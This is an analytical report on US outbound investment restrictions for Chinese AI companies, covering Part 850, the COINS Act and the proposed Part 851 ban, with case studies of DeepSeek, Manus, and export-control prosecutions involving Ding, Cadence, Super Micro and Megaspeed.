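BIS's lists restrict what a Chinese company can buy from American suppliers, but they don't stop an American investor from buying part of the company. A separate Treasury programme has governed such investments since 2 January 2025. It bans some American investments in Chinese AI, chip and quantum companies and requires investors to report others. For AI, which rule applies depends on what a company's systems are for and how much computation was used to train them. In October 2026 Treasury proposed to drop these criteria and ban most private American investment in Chinese companies that develop AI.

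### Why investment has its own rules

China has ample money for AI from large state funds and many private investors, and a Chinese hedge fund backed DeepSeek. President Biden's Executive Order 14105 of August 2023, which began the US outbound investment programme, therefore addressed more than capital. US Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026) says the order was aimed partly at the "intangible benefits" that often accompany American investment and help companies succeed. The order's examples include managerial help, a better reputation, and introductions to skilled people and other investors.

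Suppose a Californian venture fund buys a tenth of a robotics start-up in Shenzhen and takes a seat on its board. Over the next two years, one of the fund's partners finds the founders a chief engineer, persuades them to drop a product that had failed at another company, and introduces them to investors in Singapore. The partner needs no export licence for any of this, because general business advice is not controlled technology. If the start-up later sells robots to the PLA, the partner's help will have contributed to those robots.

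Export controls are poorly suited to this kind of help because it isn't transferred at a single moment. Neither the partner nor an official reviewing the deal would know at the start what advice the company will need. But the share purchase has a date and a price, so the government can regulate that instead. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that some members of Congress have sought since 2016 to address the transfer of American technology and know-how through investment in China.

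### Who and what the current rules cover

Treasury issued the rules in November 2024 in *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024), as Part 850 of Title 31 of the Code of Federal Regulations. They apply to "US persons", whom Dechert's *The Outbound Investment Net Widens* (2026) describes as American citizens and permanent residents anywhere in the world, companies organised under American law and their foreign branches, and anyone in the United States. An American company must also report certain investments by foreign companies it controls and take all reasonable steps to stop them from making banned investments.

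The rules cover purchases of shares or rights to acquire shares, and loans that can convert into shares or give the lender similar rights, according to Akin's *Treasury Proposes To Significantly Expand Prohibitions On US Outbound Investment* (2026). They also cover joint ventures, some stakes in foreign funds, and new operations in China that will do restricted work. They generally don't cover ordinary bank loans to Chinese AI companies or purchases of their software.

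A company can count as Chinese because of where it is organised or run, or because of who owns it. If people or organisations from China, Hong Kong or Macau hold at least half of it, it counts as Chinese even if its office is elsewhere. A Chinese citizen's shares count towards that half unless the person is also an American citizen or permanent resident.

The investor must investigate the company and decide whether the deal is banned, reportable or neither, because Treasury does not license investments as BIS licenses exports. The investor can complete a reportable deal and then has 30 days to notify Treasury. National Law Review's *An Outbound Hole in Your Compliance Manual Can Be Costly* (2026) warns fund managers that there is no published list of the companies the rules cover. As with exports, duties depend on what the party knows, but an investor is also responsible for what it could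 have learned from a reasonable inquiry.

### The tiers for AI

The table shows how Part 850 treats investments in Chinese companies that develop AI. LexBlog gives the two general computing thresholds, and JD Supra's *Final Rule Implementing U.S. Outbound Investments Restrictions Goes into Effect* gives the lower threshold for biological data.

| | Banned | Allowed, but the investor must notify Treasury |
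|---|---|---|
| Use of the AI system | The company intends it for military, government-intelligence or mass-surveillance use, or designed it only for such use | The company designed it for such use among others, or intends it for cybersecurity, digital forensics or controlling robots |
| Operations used in training | More than 10²⁵, or more than 10²⁴ if the training data are mainly biological sequences | More than 10²³ |

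The AI part of the rules covers an investment only if the company's systems meet at least one of these conditions.

DeepSeek-V3 shows how the computing thresholds work. The model has 671 billion parameters, but it uses only 37 billion of them to process any one token, which saves a great deal of computation. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter per token, the training took

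6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

That is about 33 times the notification threshold but only a third of the level at which the ban begins. In January 2025, an American could have bought shares in a Chinese company with a model close to the best in the world, provided the buyer told Treasury afterwards. If V3 had used all its parameters for every token, the figure would have been about 6 × 10²⁵, above the computing threshold for a ban. DeepSeek's more efficient design thus left it in the less restricted tier without making its model less useful to the PLA.

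LLaMA-13B, the probable basis of ChatBIT, took about 8 × 10²² operations to train. An investment in a Chinese company that had trained a model with that much computation would not have needed a notification on computing grounds.

An investment in DeepSeek would be banned if the company intended any of its systems for military use, however little computation their training took. The State Department official's accusation in June 2025 would put an investor in a difficult position, because the official was anonymous and DeepSeek's published models have no stated military purpose.

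An investment that would otherwise need only a notification is banned if the Chinese company is on certain US blacklists, including BIS's Entity List. By not publishing DeepSeek's approved listing, BIS has also left investors freer to invest in the company than they would be if it were listed.

### Notifications and the first penalty

Treasury received about 100 notifications in the programme's first 21 months. They came from venture funds, asset managers, investment banks and individuals, and covered both chips and AI. The notifications are confidential, so nobody outside the government can tell how many of the companies receiving investment sell to the PLA. The total is also a poor measure of compliance, because it excludes investments that investors failed to report.

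Treasury announced its first penalty under the Outbound Investment Security Program on 7 October 2026. In July, it had fined Amidi, an American company, $200,000 for not reporting an investment of $92,478. Amidi is the parent of Plug and Play Tech Center, a Silicon Valley venture firm, according to WilmerHale's *Treasury Issues First Civil Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026). A Chinese fund that Amidi controlled had made the investment in April 2025, buying a stake in Noematrix, a private Shanghai company that develops AI for robots.

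National Law Review's *Treasury Announces First Civil Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026) notes that the investment itself appears to have been lawful. Amidi's offence was missing the notification. Treasury said nothing to suggest that Noematrix had military customers.

Amidi's fine was more than twice the value of the investment but only about 53 percent of the maximum. The maximum is $377,700 or twice the value of the deal, whichever is higher, according to Mondaq's *Treasury Issues First Penalty Under The Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026). For a deal this small, the fixed amount applies.

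Treasury found the investment through its own monitoring, which is encouraging for enforcement because the buyer was a fund in China and the sum was tiny. But the penalty came more than a year after the investment, and Treasury had announced no other case by then. One small fine is too little evidence to tell whether Treasury would also detect a larger investor that was trying to hide.

### Manus and what makes a company Chinese

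The Chinese start-up Butterfly Effect, which had offices in Beijing and Wuhan, launched Manus in March 2025. Manus is an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as browsing the internet and writing reports with little supervision. That spring the Californian venture firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in the company. Earlier investors included Tencent and HSG, a Chinese firm that had separated from the American investor Sequoia.

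By May, Treasury had reportedly contacted Benchmark about the deal, according to Torres Trade Law's *Outbound Enforcement Has Started; Treasury Contacting U.S. Investors* (2025), which described Manus as headquartered in Beijing. Over the summer, the start-up closed its offices in China, laid off staff there and moved to Singapore. China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026) says Manus's parent also reincorporated in Singapore, which let it avoid the American restrictions on investment in Chinese AI.

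The move could affect later investments, but it should not have changed the status of Benchmark's, which depended on where the company was run and who owned it when Benchmark invested. Even a later investor could not rely on the new address alone, because the company would still count as Chinese under Part 850 if Chinese citizens owned half of it.

Benchmark's better argument may have been that Manus did not develop an AI system. Part 850 covers only companies that do, and Manus ran on other companies' models. Steptoe's *Treasury Proposes Expanded Outbound Investment Restrictions Under The COINS Act* (2026) explains that, under the current rules, a company that uses someone else's model counts as a developer only if it does something like substantially modifying the model. Writing software that controls which website a model opens next may not qualify, although Manus's value came from that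 software.

Treasury has not published its conclusions. Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) says that Treasury struggled to justify its review after the company moved to Singapore. The penalty against Amidi was the programme's first known enforcement action, so Treasury had announced none against Benchmark by October 2026.

Meta bought Manus in late December 2025 for more than $2 billion. The American investment rules in Part 850 probably allowed the purchase even if Manus still counted as Chinese, because they exempt a buyout of all of a company's Chinese owners if the company then ceases to be Chinese under the rules. The exception makes sense, since such a purchase brings the company, with its technology and staff, under American ownership.

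Beijing objected for the same reason. Chinese regulators began reviewing the purchase in January and in March barred two of the founders from leaving the country, according to The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*. Small (2026) reports in *Meta Thought It Had a $2 Billion Deal for AI Startup Manus* that the review concerned possible breaches of China's own export controls and technology-transfer laws. On 27 April China's main economic planning agency prohibited foreign investment in Manus and ordered Meta to undo the purchase.

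A person briefed on the decision told the Financial Times that it was mostly a warning, because a completed deal is hard to reverse. But on 11 August Manus announced that it would become independent again and delete some users' data from the period since Meta bought it, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026).

Founders and investors had hoped to free companies from both governments' restrictions by moving them to Singapore, a practice that Small calls "Singapore-washing". The Manus case shows how unreliable this is. Washington was unsure whether a company with Chinese founders and a Singapore address was still Chinese. Beijing evidently thought it was, and could enforce its view because two of the founders were in China. No published account connects Manus with the PLA, so the case is evidence of the rules' limits rather than of military use of American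 money.

### The COINS Act

The programme began as an executive order, which any later president could have revoked. On 18 December 2025 Congress wrote it into law through the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act, part of the annual defence law. The act adds supercomputing and hypersonic systems to the fields covered, and extends the rules beyond China to Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro. According to Mondaq's *COINS Act Codifies And Expands Outbound Investment Rules*, the extra countries will probably make little difference, because American sanctions already restrict most investment there.

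The act gives Treasury 450 days, until 13 March 2027, to issue new regulations. It also lets Treasury add technologies that support a listed country's military, intelligence or surveillance capabilities. Treasury must create a procedure for investors to ask whether a planned deal is banned, and a programme to find deals that investors should have reported.

Congress authorised up to $150 million to carry this out. But Skadden's *US Treasury’s ‘Reverse CFIUS’ Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified* (2026) reported in January that Treasury had requested less than $10 million and seven new staff. That would be a small team to look for hidden investments across several industries.

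A provision that deals more directly with the Chinese military allows the president to sanction foreign persons connected to China that knowingly have significant operations in the country's defence or surveillance-technology sectors, according to Latham & Watkins. The act does not require the president to use this power.

### The proposed ban

Treasury proposed its new rules, to be called Part 851, on 22 October 2026. The public comment period ends on 7 December, and Part 850 stays in force until the final rules take effect.

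Part 851 would ban covered investments in any Chinese company that develops any AI system, regardless of the system's purpose or the amount of computation behind it. Treasury calls these systems "super intelligence", but the term as it uses it includes ordinary ones. AI would no longer have a notification tier.

The definition of an AI system includes generative models and any application, tool or machine that runs on one. Treasury names agents, robots, self-driving vehicles and drones as examples. A company would count as a developer even if it only enhanced or extended someone else's model. For example, a Shanghai company that builds a hotel-booking agent on Alibaba's Qwen and sells it to hotels would be a developer. One that adapts Qwen only to answer its own employees' questions would not, because Treasury exempts internal, non-commercial use of other companies' systems.

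The word "develop" would also cover doing the work through affiliates or directing it at a high level. A holding company that employs no programmers but approves its subsidiary's AI plans could therefore be a developer, as Holland & Knight's *No Quantum Of Solace* (2026) explains.

Part 851 would also define Chinese companies more broadly. It would include any entity whose management a Chinese person or organisation can direct, through shares, a contract or other means. BIS's suspended Affiliates Rule, by contrast, counts only ownership. A company's principal place of business could also be wherever it does its main work, regardless of its official headquarters. Rhodium Group thinks Treasury wrote this part to prevent another Manus.

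The changes would answer most of the questions that the Manus case raised. Building an agent on another company's model would count as development, and a Singapore address would not exempt a company run from Beijing. Even after Manus moved its staff, it would probably still have counted as Chinese if its founders were Chinese citizens and controlled it. But American funds could then be barred from a Singapore company controlled by its Chinese founder while remaining free to invest in one with the same products and customers whose founder was Malaysian.

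The new rules would not apply to investments made before they took effect, but they would generally apply to later investments in the same companies. A fund that bought shares in a Chinese start-up in 2025 could keep them but usually could not join the start-up's next fundraising round, unless it had already made a binding commitment to invest. Treasury could order an investor to sell a banned stake and fine it up to twice the value of the deal or a fixed amount of at least $250,000, whichever was higher. National Law Review's *Revised Outbound Investment Rule Extends Coverage to Biotech and 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) notes that the proposed text omits the current rules' reference to criminal penalties.

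### Exceptions and technology-transfer contracts

Investors could still buy publicly traded shares and shares in funds registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. A passive investor could put up to $2 million into a foreign fund, or more with a binding assurance that the fund would not use the money for a banned deal. Banks could hold shares temporarily while helping a company to list on a stock exchange. Treasury also proposes to exempt deals worth no more than $50,000 over 12 months, but only from notification, so the exemption would not permit any covered AI investments, all of which would be banned.

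The treatment of contracts is less clear. Investments often come with other agreements, such as a contract to supply the company with parts. Treasury would exempt contracts and purchases of materials that are secondary to an investment, but according to Holland & Knight, the exemption would not cover contracts that transfer technology or technical knowledge.

Part 851 would ban a joint venture between an American carmaker and a self-driving company in Guangzhou. If the carmaker instead bought no shares and signed a contract to share its test data and engineering methods, the outcome could depend on whether Treasury considered the contract a joint venture. The proposed definition does not require the partners to form a new company. An agreement under which both sides contributed staff and shared the profits would look much more like a joint venture than a contract for six months of advice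 at a fixed fee.

Treasury has asked for comments on what "contractual arrangements" should include. A broad definition would bring the programme closer to controlling technical help itself, which export law mostly does not do. It could also cover ordinary commercial agreements between companies that do not want to own part of each other. A narrow definition would let companies replace an investment with a contract that transfers the same knowledge.

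### Thresholds or a flat ban

Treasury's criticism of the thresholds is sound. It argues that no single measure is enough to identify advanced models, and that a system's intended use has become harder to isolate. According to National Law Review's *Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Bans Biotech and Chinese AI*, Treasury also points out that developers now improve models in ways that a count of training operations does not capture well, including using synthetic data and new methods of training after the main run.

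DeepSeek-V3 supports this argument, since it came close to the best American models using a third of the computation that would trigger the ban. Distillation is another problem, because a Chinese company that trains its model on Claude's answers benefits from computation that Anthropic paid for, but the estimate would normally count only the company's own training.

Tests of intended use have a similar weakness. They cover a company that sets out to make military software, but a company may also develop a general model for offices that a contractor installs for the PLA two years later. When the American fund invested, the developer could honestly have said it had no military plans.

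But a flat ban would cover many companies of no obvious interest to the PLA. Holland & Knight expects it to reach most Chinese companies whose products include AI, including those that use other companies' models. As more software includes such models, the ban could come to cover nearly all American investment in Chinese technology start-ups. Georgetown's study of PLA contracts does not show that such companies generally serve the military.

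Treasury could limit the ban to companies that train their own models. That would exempt the hotel-booking agent, but also contractors that build military products on published models. A company that builds drone-swarm software on Qwen is a greater military concern than one that trains a small model to translate novels.

A better compromise would be to ban investment in developers of general-purpose models and in companies that work on military uses, robots or surveillance, and to require investors to notify Treasury of investments in other companies that sell AI products. Treasury would then still receive reports about the rest of the industry, whereas a flat ban would end them because investors do not report deals they are not allowed to make. The compromise would be harder to apply than a flat ban, though, and some companies would misdescribe their products to stay in the notification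 tier.

A flat ban would spare investors from estimating how many operations a private company used in training, a figure most companies do not publish. Investors would still have to find out who controls the company and whether it develops AI. Treasury may create a public database of covered companies, according to National Law Review's *Treasury Proposes Expansion of the Outbound Investment Program* (2026). That would save investors much of this work, although a company missing from the database could still be off limits.

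It is uncertain how much a ban would slow Chinese AI. The strongest Chinese developers can raise money at home, so a young company without famous founders would probably lose more from the ban than DeepSeek or Alibaba. European or Gulf investors could replace some American ones, and some might bring the same contacts and experience, which were the main reason for the rules. The COINS Act encourages the government to work with allies on similar rules, and Rhodium Group expects Washington to press its trading partners to adopt them.

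### What investors and partners could still do

The exception for publicly traded shares leaves a large part of the industry open to American investors. They could still buy Alibaba's shares on the New York Stock Exchange, even though Alibaba trains some of China's best models and the Pentagon has put it on its list of Chinese military companies. Under Part 851, that listing would turn notifiable deals in other technologies, such as some kinds of chips, into banned ones, but it would not remove the exception for traded shares.

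Someone who buys a few shares on an exchange usually pays another shareholder, not the company, and brings it no advice or contacts. The exception for publicly traded securities therefore fits the purpose of the rules reasonably well. McDermott's *OISP's publicly traded securities exception, COINS Act* explains that it does not cover purchases that give the buyer more than the standard protections of a minority shareholder, so an American fund could not use it to get a board seat. Still, demand from American investors can raise a company's share price, which makes it cheaper to raise money by issuing new shares. K&L Gates' *US Treasury's COINS Act Proposal Would Broaden AI Investment Prohibitions* (2026) predicts that the ban will fall most heavily on private companies, including those preparing to list. A smaller Chinese AI company would lose access to American venture funds, while a rival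 that was already listed could still attract American shareholders.

Part 850 bars Americans from knowingly directing a foreign fund into an investment that an American could not lawfully make. Part 851 would also require American managers of foreign funds to report the notifiable deals they direct. However, an American partner at a London fund can stay out of a decision to invest in a Chinese company, and the fund's other partners can then make the investment.

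Most technical cooperation that involves no purchase of shares would remain outside the programme. A professor could still write a paper with a colleague at Beihang, subject to the conditions on federal grants. A chip company could still give a Chinese customer engineering help of the kind DeepSeek received, if the contract did not amount to a joint venture. A new corporate laboratory in Beijing, like the one Microsoft opened in 1998, might count as a banned investment because the American company would own it. But the company's researchers could do much the same work with Chinese colleagues from a laboratory in Singapore, and no investment rule would prevent them from later joining a Chinese company.

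## Prosecutions: stolen designs, disguised buyers and diverted servers

Most of the transfers described so far were lawful, or nobody has shown otherwise. Other American technology reaches China through theft, smuggling, or sales to blacklisted buyers using other names. Prosecutors in these cases can obtain emails, delivery records and admissions, so their evidence is often stronger than a procurement notice or a joint paper.

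The main cases have reached different stages. A jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing AI trade secrets. Cadence, which makes chip-design tools, admitted selling to a Chinese military university. One of three people charged with diverting Super Micro servers has pleaded guilty. Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, is under investigation and denies wrongdoing.

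### Linwei Ding and Google's trade secrets

Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google in 2019 and became a US permanent resident in 2021. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to a personal cloud account, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages described Google's own AI chips and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer.

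While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a young Chinese company. In 2023 he founded his own, Zhisuan, and told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

FBI agents arrested Ding in March 2024 on four counts of trade-secret theft (Tucker, 2024, *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese firms*). Prosecutors later expanded the case to seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage. Espionage also requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or its agents. In January 2026 a jury convicted him on all 14 counts.

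Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions in August. He found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended, while copying the files, that the Chinese government would benefit, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. Some of the prosecution's clearest evidence of a state link came from after the copying, in late 2023, when Ding applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai and wrote that he would "help China to have computing power infrastructure capabilities" of an international standard. Prosecutors also presented evidence that he meant to help two state-controlled organisations.

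Chhabria required proof of what Ding himself knew at the time. That proof would be unnecessary if military-civil fusion made every Chinese technology company an arm of the state, because anyone who stole for such a company would presumably know that the state would benefit. No public evidence connects Zhisuan with the PLA.

On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison, above the standard range of zero to six months, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. Ding must also pay a $25,000 fine and more than $189,000 in restitution. He is appealing his conviction, and the Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage counts.

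The State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, the start-up programme MiraclePlus and three related organisations in October. It said MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan seed money in return for a stake, according to the Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* (2026) reported that MiraclePlus denies investing in Zhisuan. The sanctions are an administrative decision, and no court has ruled on the claim about MiraclePlus.

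Ding was convicted of theft, a more serious offence than prosecutors alleged in many university cases under the China Initiative, but not of breaking export law. Once he was a permanent resident, Google could show him controlled technology without making a deemed export. Taking that technology to China might have needed a licence, but only Google's own security could have stopped him from copying it beforehand.

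### Cadence and the National University of Defense Technology

Cadence Design Systems, of San Jose, California, sells the software and hardware that engineers use to design chips and test the designs before manufacture. On 18 February 2015, the day BIS put the National University of Defense Technology on the Entity List, Cadence's export control officer emailed colleagues that sales to the university would now need licences. But Cadence's Chinese subsidiary kept supplying the university without a licence for more than five years, through a customer account called Central South CAD Center.

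In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2025), Cadence admitted to at least 56 illegal exports worth about $45.3 million. These were 10 hardware sales, 17 software sales, 7 sales of chip-design technology and 22 hardware loans. The department's later case summary gives a total of 59 exports. Many of the items were lightly controlled, and an ordinary Chinese university could usually have bought them without a licence.

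The subsidiary's staff installed equipment on the university's campus and dealt directly with its professors. Some employees hid the connection from Cadence's compliance staff, which until 2019 had only one export control officer for the whole company. They also had a financial motive, since commissions on this account may have made up almost half of one salesperson's pay in 2020.

Cadence discovered the problem in mid-2020, when a recent change to BIS's military end-user rule led it to review its customers in China. Compliance staff could find no public record that Central South CAD Center existed, and Cadence's own files listed contacts who used university email addresses. Trying to trace the buyer's owners, as the suspended Affiliates Rule would require, might have exposed the problem years earlier, because the company apparently did not exist.

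Cadence stopped selling to the account in September 2020 but then agreed to transfer its contracts to Phytium, a chip designer with close ties to the university. Phytium promised in writing that nobody connected with a blacklisted organisation would use the tools. The January 2026 rule on H200 sales relies on similar promises. Some Cadence employees considered the two customers the same, and the company already knew where its earlier exports had gone. Cadence transferred software and technology to Phytium until February 2021, the month BIS demanded its records.

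The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) fined Cadence $95 million, according to its *Cadence Design Systems to Pay $95 Million Penalty to BIS* (2025). The plea agreement added a criminal fine and the forfeiture of $45.3 million. After credits for overlapping payments, the total was just over $140.6 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Cadence Design Systems, Inc* (2025). Cadence got a 20 percent reduction in its criminal fine for cooperating and improving its compliance, but no credit for voluntary disclosure, because it had not reported the exports itself.

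The total is about 3.1 times the value of the exports. Suppose, unrealistically, that the whole $45.3 million was profit and that a company cared only about money. It would then lose by breaking the law if its chance of being caught was higher than

45.3 ÷ 140.6 ≈ 32%.

Real profits would be smaller, which would lower that figure, and a conviction also damages a company's reputation. But a fine of this size deters much less if companies expect to escape detection.

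Cadence's admission is far stronger evidence of a transfer to the PLA than a tender or a count of joint papers. Phytium also reportedly supplied processors for the series of supercomputers that had led BIS to blacklist the university. But the agreement does not identify any chip that the university designed with Cadence's tools, so the tools' military value is unknown.

### The Super Micro servers

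Super Micro Computer, also of San Jose, builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026 prosecutors charged its co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, its Taiwan manager Ruei-Tsang Chang and an outside broker, Ting-Wei Sun, with conspiring to divert such servers to China. Super Micro is not a defendant and says it was a victim.

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 at the defendants' direction. The department puts the value of servers that illegally reached China at no less than $510 million, but that figure covers only late April to mid-May 2025. News reports often give the $2.5 billion in purchases as the value of the diverted goods.

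If an eight-chip server cost $500,000, $510 million would have bought about 1,000 servers with some 8,000 chips. That is roughly four times as many chips as DeepSeek used to train V3, in about three weeks. (The United States now licenses some sales of the H200, one of the chips involved, but the defendants had no licence.)

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). Chang has not appeared in court. Prosecutors must still prove their case against Liaw and Chang.

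The indictment describes buyers in China but does not identify any of them as military. A week after the indictment became public, Baptista (2026) reported for Reuters that four Chinese universities, two of them linked to the PLA, had bought Super Micro servers with restricted chips over the previous year. Beihang University bought a workstation with four Nvidia A100s, and Harbin Institute of Technology bought a system with eight, although both universities are blacklisted.

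The evidence does not connect these purchases with the alleged conspiracy. Baptista could not establish where the universities' servers came from, and the indictment concerns the H100, H200 and B200, which are newer than the universities' A100s. The A100s could have come from another smuggler or a second-hand dealer.

The *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) from C4ADS, a research organisation in Washington, identified more purchases of this kind in Chinese procurement contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026. Universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted American-designed chips for about $1.7 million, or some $30,000 each. These numbers are tiny compared with the Super Micro case, but small purchases may matter more to the PLA than their value suggests, since running a trained model takes few chips.

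### The investigation of Megaspeed

Megaspeed rents out computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. Its assets rose from $33 million to $3 billion in 2024, according to The Standard's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026). A sister company in Malaysia bought at least $4.8 billion of equipment containing Nvidia technology between June 2024 and February 2026, according to trade records reported in Hindustan Times' *Nvidia business partner Megaspeed denies ‘illegal transfer of AI chips’ to China* (2026).

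The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, a Singaporean company, in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. According to Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024*, investigators asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, and in June BIS officials and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the same month. The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation but has disclosed no charges.

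Senator Tom Cotton alleges that Megaspeed was a front for Chinese military companies, according to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang showed "complete disregard for U.S. security interests"*. No public evidence proves this. Megaspeed said in December 2025 that inspections by BIS, the Malaysian government and Nvidia had found no illegal transfers. CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reported that the company hired an American law firm in November 2026 to count its chips and check its compliance.

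Counting Megaspeed's chips could test the accusation that it shipped some to China, but it would not show who had used the chips remotely. If Chinese companies did rent them, that was not necessarily illegal before the November rule on foreign data centres.

BIS put Megaspeed on the Entity List in November 2026, 17 months after the inspection. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that several departments had supported a listing for months and that Commerce was responsible for the process, according to IBTimes UK's *'Not to Stab Each Other'* (2026). Cotton asked why little had happened until the company made headlines. Investigators sometimes avoid public action while they collect evidence, so the delay doesn't by itself show that anyone protected Megaspeed. But a listing needs far less proof than a prosecution, and suppliers could sell to Megaspeed more freely until it was listed.

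### Detection and recovery

The table gives the earliest date on which somebody is publicly known to have noticed each problem. Investigators may have had suspicions earlier.

| Case | Conduct began | Who noticed, and when | Delay | Legal status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding | May 2022 | Google, December 2023 | About 18 months | Convicted of theft; espionage convictions overturned; both sides appealing |
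| Cadence | February 2015 | The company's compliance staff, mid-2020 | More than 5 years | Admitted by the company |
| Super Micro servers | About October 2023 | Not public; Commerce inspected in December 2025 | Up to about 26 months | One guilty plea; two defendants not convicted |
| Megaspeed | Not established | Commerce Department, 2024 | Unknown | Under investigation; no charges disclosed |

Google noticed Ding after he uploaded more files in December 2023, according to the original indictment. In both his case and Cadence's, a company with access to its own records noticed first. Cadence was not punished until it settled in July 2025, more than four years after BIS demanded its records. A separate federal chip-smuggling indictment in Florida alleges conduct from September 2023 to November 2025, about as long as the period in the Super Micro case. These are all cases that somebody discovered,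 so they may understate how long a typical violation lasts.

There is little sign that anyone recovered much of the technology. FBI agents seized Ding's devices, but the seizure could not erase any other copies or what he remembered. Cadence's statement of facts does not mention the return of any equipment, even though 22 of the exports were loans. In the Super Micro case, authorities in Taiwan seized 50 servers, according to ServerNews' *Подрядчик Supermicro Тин-Вэй Сунь признался в контрабанде серверов с ИИ-чипами NVIDIA* (2026). If those servers belonged to the same shipments as the roughly 1,000 estimated above, the authorities seized about 5 percent of them.

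### BIS's resources and end-use checks

Congress gave BIS about $191 million for the 2024 fiscal year and about $235 million for 2026. In the mid-2020s the bureau had fewer than 600 employees to write rules, judge licence applications and enforce the law. It had about a dozen export control officers abroad, and in 2023 a single officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. The company at the centre of the Super Micro case bought servers worth more than ten times BIS's annual budget.

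In an end-use check, an officer visits a foreign buyer before BIS grants a licence or after the goods arrive, to see whether the buyer is genuine and is using the goods as promised. BIS carried out roughly 1,500 checks worldwide in fiscal year 2023. In China, it managed only dozens a year in the late 2010s.

The main obstacle in China is that officers need the government's permission to carry out checks and must work under its supervision, and adding more officers would not change that. An October 2022 policy gives Beijing some reason to cooperate. If a foreign government prevents a check for 60 days, BIS can put the buyer on the Unverified List, and after another 60 days it can begin moving the buyer to the Entity List. The threat is weaker when Washington is holding back listings to preserve a trade truce.

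Even a completed check may not reveal that servers have been diverted. Before the Commerce Department's inspection in the Super Micro case, Sun helped set out replica servers in place of those already sent to China, according to the indictment. Super Micro's own auditors had seen a similar display four months earlier. Officers would learn more by switching on a sample of the servers and comparing the chips with Nvidia's records than by counting boxes, but that takes technical staff and more time.

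Singapore's police joined the Megaspeed inspection and are investigating possible breaches of Singaporean law, but the government does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls.

### More money or different rules

The Cadence case is good evidence that a larger compliance staff can help. One export control officer missed the university's account for years, but a proper review of the company's records exposed it within months. Extra investigators at BIS could similarly look for buyers with no corporate history or small companies that suddenly order billions of dollars' worth of servers. Large shipments of chips are relatively easy to investigate, because few companies make the servers and most of their records are outside China.

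But BIS already knew about Megaspeed in 2024, and more inspectors could not have made the Commerce Department publish a listing. More money would also do little to control what an engineer remembers, a file copied in China or eight chips in a military laboratory.

The two criticisms therefore apply to different controls. BIS probably has too little money to police large chip shipments through third countries, where more staff could prevent a good deal of smuggling. But it would struggle on almost any realistic budget to enforce promises about use inside China, because its officers cannot freely check that use.

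At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he believed that people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips, but maintained that the company had complied with export controls (Mollman and Feldman 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). If chips could reliably report their location, which is the aim of the proposed Chip Security Act, BIS could rely less on warehouse visits to learn that a shipment had gone to China. But the location would not show whether a bank or the PLA was using the chips.
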